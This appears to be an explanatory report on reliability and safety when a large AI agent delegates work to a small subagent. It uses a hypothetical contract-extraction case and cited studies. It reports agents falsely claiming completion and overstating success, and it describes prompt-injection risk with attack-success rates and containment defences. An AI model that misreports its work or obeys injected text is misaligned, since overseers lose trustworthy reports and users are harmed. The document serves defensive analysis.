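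The 37% figure also holds only if nobody repairs any errors. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates they sampled, and reasoning errors were equally common in successes and failures. The biggest difference was that agents held on to a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a check catches nine out of ten of its errors, and the agent gets one retry when an error is caught. The success rate per step rises to 99.89%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 37% to about 90%. Nearly all the remaining failures are errors that the check missed.

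Formal proof is the extreme case of checkable work, because a program can check every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents reproducing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The job was so long that it would have failed if errors had accumulated.

Delegating document edits is risky when nothing checks the results. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. By the end, even the best models of last spring had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, through occasional severe errors that stayed in the file and accumulated. Newer models may well do better, but it still seems wise to have Ember write its findings in a separate file instead of repeatedly rewriting the original.

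### Loud failures and silent ones

A retry only helps if something triggers it. A failed test, a tool call that the application rejects, or a record with a missing field triggers one, but a missed clause or a false report that the work is finished doesn't.

False reports of completion are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where a program checks the apps' data directly. Among agents that explicitly signalled completion, 75.8% of failures were falsely reported as successes. The rate was higher on easier tasks, because the agents looked around briefly and then declared the task done. This is a problem for Ember, which is meant to get the easy tasks.

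An agent can also make every tool call successfully and still leave the task undone. *RUIBench* (2026), which had coding agents control robots, found that Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. The agents made most of those claims without checking the scene again. In a further test, telling the agent which actions had failed lowered the share of failures with a completion claim only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

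Ember readily declines to answer factual questions, which might make some otherwise silent errors visible. But this doesn't help when an agent stops reading too early, because it has no indication that it should decline.

### One wrong number on its way to a decision

Suppose the shop asks Wonder which supplier contracts to end before they renew. Its contract with Harwell Packaging renews for another year on 1 March. Wonder gives Ember the 44-page contract and asks for the notice period. Ember reads the first 20 pages, finds the clause on page 14 and stops. It never reaches the amendment on page 41, which raises the period from 60 days to 90. It reports:

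> Harwell Packaging: 60 days' notice (page 14, "not less than sixty (60) days' written notice"). Review complete.

Everything before the last two words, "Review complete", matches page 14. Those two words are false because Ember did not read all 44 pages, but they would look the same if it had.

Wonder copies "60 days" into a table of suppliers and leaves out the quotation and page number. It counts back from 1 March to get a deadline of 31 December, so it schedules two weeks for collecting rival quotes and plans to send notice on 14 December. A second subagent gets a brief that begins "Harwell requires 60 days' notice" and writes a good letter. The real deadline was 1 December, so the notice is late and the shop pays for another year of packaging.

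Wonder's arithmetic and the letter were both correct, but the number became harder to question at each handoff. Ember's report gave a page reference for the number, Wonder's table gave only the number, and the second brief stated it as a fact.

In the best-known survey of such failures, Cemri and colleagues examined more than 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent systems in 2025. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that they sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: flaws in the system's design (such as ambiguous specifications), breakdowns between agents, and weak verification. The Harwell mistake has elements of all three, since the brief didn't require Ember to look for amendments, the source was lost in the handoff, and nobody checked the result. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better base models wouldn't be enough to fix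 all 14 types.

Some of this research may make the pairing of Wonder and Ember look worse than it is. Pitre and colleagues studied peer agents arguing with one another, whereas Wonder can treat Ember as a tool with a defined input and output. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that agents work together efficiently in that kind of relationship and have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived equals.

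### What the checks catch and what they cost

Checking output against a schema costs almost nothing, because an ordinary program can do it. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents with a single attempt at drawing a three-dimensional part claimed to be done in 153 of 156 attempts, but only 98 of those 153 parts were correct. Of the other 55, 22 were valid solids of the wrong shape. The remaining 33 apparently weren't valid solids, so a format check could have rejected them without any knowledge of the task. That would have raised the share of "done" claims that were true from 64% to 82%.

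The Harwell record would pass because 60 is a number. A schema can also require a list of the pages read, which a program can compare with the length of the contract. The harness's log is a better source for that list than Ember.

Requiring a quotation for each extracted fact adds a few dozen output tokens and lets a program search the page for the quoted words. This catches invented clauses but not Ember's mistake, because the quotation is real.

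*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a service that extracts values from electronic datasheets and then searches the source for each quoted value. The service raised a flag only when the search tool crashed, so it didn't flag values that were missing from the source.

The same study tested two rules for checking how the model got its answer. One flagged runs in which the model never navigated the datasheet, and the other flagged runs in which it navigated but didn't cross-check. Together they caught all 50 faulty runs planted with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers had planted those faults by removing the tools whose use the rules check, so the perfect score mostly confirms that the rules work as intended. But a similar rule, "flag any contract with unopened pages", would have caught the Harwell error at no extra cost.

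Tests do much of the checking for code, but they only cover what somebody thought to test. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified about 340 unfaithful claims in agents' reports and found that 69.3% overstated the task's success. In one case, the agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests comparing the indexes passed, and the agent announced "All tasks complete." But the code stopped before adding the indexes if a table already had a key made of several columns.

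Stricter checks take up people's time. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) ran a security scanner on code that teams of agents had repaired, to find flaws that the tests had missed. Reviewers had to discard 82 of the suspected flaws by hand. Some of the confirmed flaws began as omissions in the plan.

Extraction has no ready-made test suite, but the shop can make an equivalent by having a person read 20 contracts, including several with amendments, and record the right answers. Running Ember on those contracts after every change to the brief would cost about six cents each time, so most of the expense would be the afternoon the person spends preparing the answers.

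A larger model can check a sample of Ember's work, as long as it checks against the source. Reading only Ember's report is much less useful. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, model judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of success. On AppWorld, which had no closing messages, they treated long, complicated series of actions as evidence instead. The best judge there scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

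Having Wonder reread a 30,000-token contract costs about 12.6 cents, compared with 0.3 cents for Ember's first reading. Rereading a random sample of 100 out of 10,000 contracts would cost about $12.60. The sample would almost certainly miss an isolated mistake like Harwell, but sampling is better at finding mistakes that Ember repeats. If Ember overlooks an amendment in 2% of contracts, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. The shop could then correct the brief and rerun all 10,000 contracts for about $32.

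If Wonder finds no errors in a sample of 100 contracts, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Wonder could also miss the amendment, particularly if the two models share blind spots from training.

Human approval is the slowest and most expensive check. In the break-even formula, even a minute of it can cost more than Ember's whole bill. It makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, and Meta recommends human confirmation before Wonder takes irreversible actions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). Asking too often is a mistake because people who have to approve every small action start approving reflexively, as Meta executives acknowledged to Axios (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

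Approval can also come too late. Harwell's deadline has already passed by 14 December, just before the letter goes out, which is the obvious time to ask a person about it. The harmful decision was to wait, and waiting involved no tool call that anyone could hold for approval. A person should instead confirm the deadline when Wonder sets it, with the contract open. That takes perhaps five minutes per supplier, so the shop might do it only for its largest contracts.

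### Instructions hidden in the material

Unlike the mistakes described so far, *prompt injection* is deliberate. Someone puts text in a web page, document or tool result, and the model takes it as an instruction. The model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same context. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but the format doesn't guarantee that they will.

Ember does most of the reading in Meta's pairing, so it handles most of the text written by outsiders, such as suppliers' contracts, customers' emails and search results. That text reaches Wonder if Ember copies it into a report. A strict schema limits what Ember can pass on. The `notice_days` field can hold only a number, but `notice_quote` can hold any sentence, so Wonder's prompt should tell it to treat `notice_quote` as evidence and never as a request.

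The most detailed figures for the Muse family are for an older and larger model. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the tests measured how often an attacker succeeded in one attempt and in at least one of five:

| Test of Muse Spark 1.1 | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, office and banking tasks | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| Short, handmade coding tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Realistic coding tasks in large projects | 24.2% | 68.2% |

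Meta ran the coding tests without any defences outside the model, so these rates reflect only the model's own resistance. On the realistic tasks, single-attempt rates ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 91.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because models vary so widely, Spark's results are a poor guide to Ember's, but they show that a model can resist every attack in a simple setting and still fail often in a long, realistic job.

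The more dependable defence is to limit what a misled subagent can do. The danger arises when one agent can read untrusted text, access private data, and change things or send messages. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* advises giving an agent no more than two of those three abilities in a session. This reduces the damage even if the model doesn't recognise the attack.

In the shop, one Ember subagent could read contracts and return fixed fields, with no way to send email or edit records. A separate subagent could update the supplier database using only those fields, without opening a contract. The split adds a handoff, and the first subagent can't correct a record when it spots a mistake. Web access also needs care, because a request to an outside site sends information out. For Spark, Meta recommends strict lists of permitted tools, isolated workspaces and filters on outgoing traffic.

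Meta follows much the same approach in its own personal agent, also called Muse. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that the company designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack. The agent runs in an isolated part of its computer and never sees real passwords or keys. It interacts with the outside world through a separate program, Sentinel, which it can't override. According to Axios, Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or asks the user, and users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

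These protections belong to the Muse app. A developer who calls Ember through the Model API has to build the equivalents.

### Meta's safety evaluation of Ember

Meta found that Ember falls below the high-risk thresholds for chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to a summary by the technology site FoneArena. Meta also tested whether Ember resists hidden instructions and whether it seeks human input before high-impact actions. Only summaries of these results seem to have circulated, without attack rates or scores. Any figures would be in the separate evaluation report that Meta links from its announcement.

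The three risk areas come from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. A model reaches the high-risk threshold if its capabilities could contribute substantially to a catastrophic scenario. Meta couldn't rule this out for Spark 1.1 in the chemical and biological area or in cybersecurity. Pogorelec reports that Meta also couldn't rule it out for Wonder in the chemical and biological area. For both models, Meta judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower after adding safeguards.

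"Below the threshold" could therefore mean that Ember isn't capable enough to be dangerous in these ways, or that its safeguards are good enough. The first would be unsurprising for a model this small. Either way, a pipeline that pairs Ember with Wonder also has Wonder's risks. The three thresholds also have little to do with ordinary failures in delegated work, such as Ember not reading a contract to the end.

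The test of whether a model seeks human input is more relevant to a subagent. Spark 1.1's results on a similar test show why the numbers would be useful. Meta put agents in workspaces with a hidden hazard or a reckless instruction, and scored them on avoiding harm and explaining the risk to the user. Spark scored 90.7% on 107 single-instruction cases, but 35.3% on 23 tasks with a longer exchange. When it recognised a risk, it held back from the harmful action 98% of the time. The weaker models mostly failed because they didn't notice the risk.

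Ember may miss problems with a task more often than Spark does, partly because it's a small model and partly because it works as a subagent. A subagent told to "delete the duplicate supplier records" can't tell that one of them has an open order unless Wonder mentions it or a tool result shows it. It also can't ask the user, so its questions go to Wonder, which might answer them without consulting anyone. A developer who wants a person to decide needs a "blocked, needs approval" result that the harness sends directly to that person.

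Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. For example, Meta disclosed that a bug in early runs of its hazard test left a stray command in the prompts, and that the agents showed signs of knowing they were in a test in about 30% of cases. After Meta fixed the bug, Spark's output mentioned suspicion of a test in 6 of 321 runs.
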